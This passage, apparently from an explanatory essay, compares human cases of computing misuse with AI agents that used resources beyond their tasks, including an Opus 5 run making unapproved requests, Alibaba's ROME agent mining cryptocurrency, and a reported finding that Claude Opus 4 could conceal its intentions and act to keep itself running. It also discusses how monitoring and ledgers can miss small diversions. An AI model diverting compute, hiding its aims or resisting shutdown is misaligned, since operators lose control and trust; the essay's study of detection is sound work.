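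It also matters who controls the records. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, which discusses a separate incident involving OpenAI's agents, Haldar argues that a process should never be able to rewrite the record of its own actions. This rule is easier to enforce on agents than on system administrators, who often maintain the logs themselves. RSIGym's ledger and Alibaba Cloud's firewall were separate from the agents they recorded.

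### The case for reassurance

These incidents could be seen as reassuring because people noticed both of them. Opus 5 had used six cents' worth of computing, about 0.01% of its budget, when its run stopped. An ordinary firewall flagged the traffic from ROME's servers, and the team traced it by comparing timestamps. Most of the human cases with known dates also ended within months, although nobody had designed those machines to catch miners. Operators can check every request an agent makes and keep everything it writes, so on this view the same institutions should be better at catching misuse by agents than they were at catching it by staff.

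Haldar holds a version of this view. He blames the OpenAI incident mainly on lapses in basic monitoring and system design, and he would examine the software around an agent before considering explanations based on the model's goals. The reply attributed to Alibaba is even more reassuring because it describes a harmless simulation that monitoring caught at once.

This is a good argument for ordinary security work, and the RSIGym incident supports it well, but ROME supports it much less. Without a reported amount or duration, nobody outside Alibaba can tell whether the mining was small, and the alerts recurred before the team understood them. The argument also assumes that operators have good monitoring. An operator that copied RSIGym's ledger but not its monitoring agent would have missed the 15 requests.

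### The case for alarm

A more worrying interpretation is that some misuse goes undetected. People discovered the known cases because they noticed strange connections or slow machines, or because a monitor happened to be reading the right transcript. The published accounts don't describe anyone finding an unapproved experiment on approved hardware, although one would be easier to hide than mining and perhaps more attractive to an agent. The lack of reported cases could mean that such experiments are rare or that nobody could detect them.

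The ROME team shares some of this concern, concluding that current models remain "markedly underdeveloped in safety, security, and controllability". Axios went further, writing that agents that go beyond their prompts "are no longer rare". Anthropic's 2025 work on AI models as insider threats also treats a trusted model as a possible source of harm. Axios notes that in May 2025 the company's researchers found that Claude Opus 4 could conceal its intentions and act to keep itself running. Such a model could presumably also choose a less conspicuous way to use a GPU.

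Publishing something doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice it, either. The ROME passage was public for about two months before it got much press attention, because it was a few paragraphs in a report about something else.

Hidden misuse is plausible, and the arithmetic of small diversions shows that ordinary accounts could miss it, but this doesn't show that it is common. The audits in RSIGym looked at behaviour as well as spending and found no other violation in 41 runs, and Zhou and colleagues reported no diversion in a campaign of 500 jobs. An operator could learn more by having a tester secretly divert a known amount of computing and checking whether the monitoring detects it.

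### The case against the comparison

The human precedent may also be a poor guide to AI agents. Khoo and the men at Sarov had salaries, careers and bank accounts, and they knew the consequences of being caught. Greed, fear and the limits of what a few people can do in their spare time shaped their cases. An agent may take computing resources because training has rewarded high scores, or because a malicious package has taken over its tools. Calling it an untrustworthy employee may lead investigators to look for a motive instead of a badly designed reward or an exposed password.

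People on LessWrong argued at length about whether the ROME agent wanted money, although the published evidence consists of network alerts and logs that could fit several explanations. Investigators can ask a human suspect what he meant to do with the coins and check his accounts. They may learn more about a model by rerunning the same task many times and changing one condition at a time, which they can't do with an employee.

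This objection is strong against predictions of how often agents will misuse computing, how long the misuse will last or what will deter them. It is much weaker against what the human cases show about monitoring the machines. GPU utilization looks the same whoever started the job, a ledger omits any use that bypasses it, and a program's name doesn't show whether its purpose was approved. These problems don't depend on the user's motives, so an operator can use the human cases to find weak points in its own records without assuming that agents think like the staff involved.
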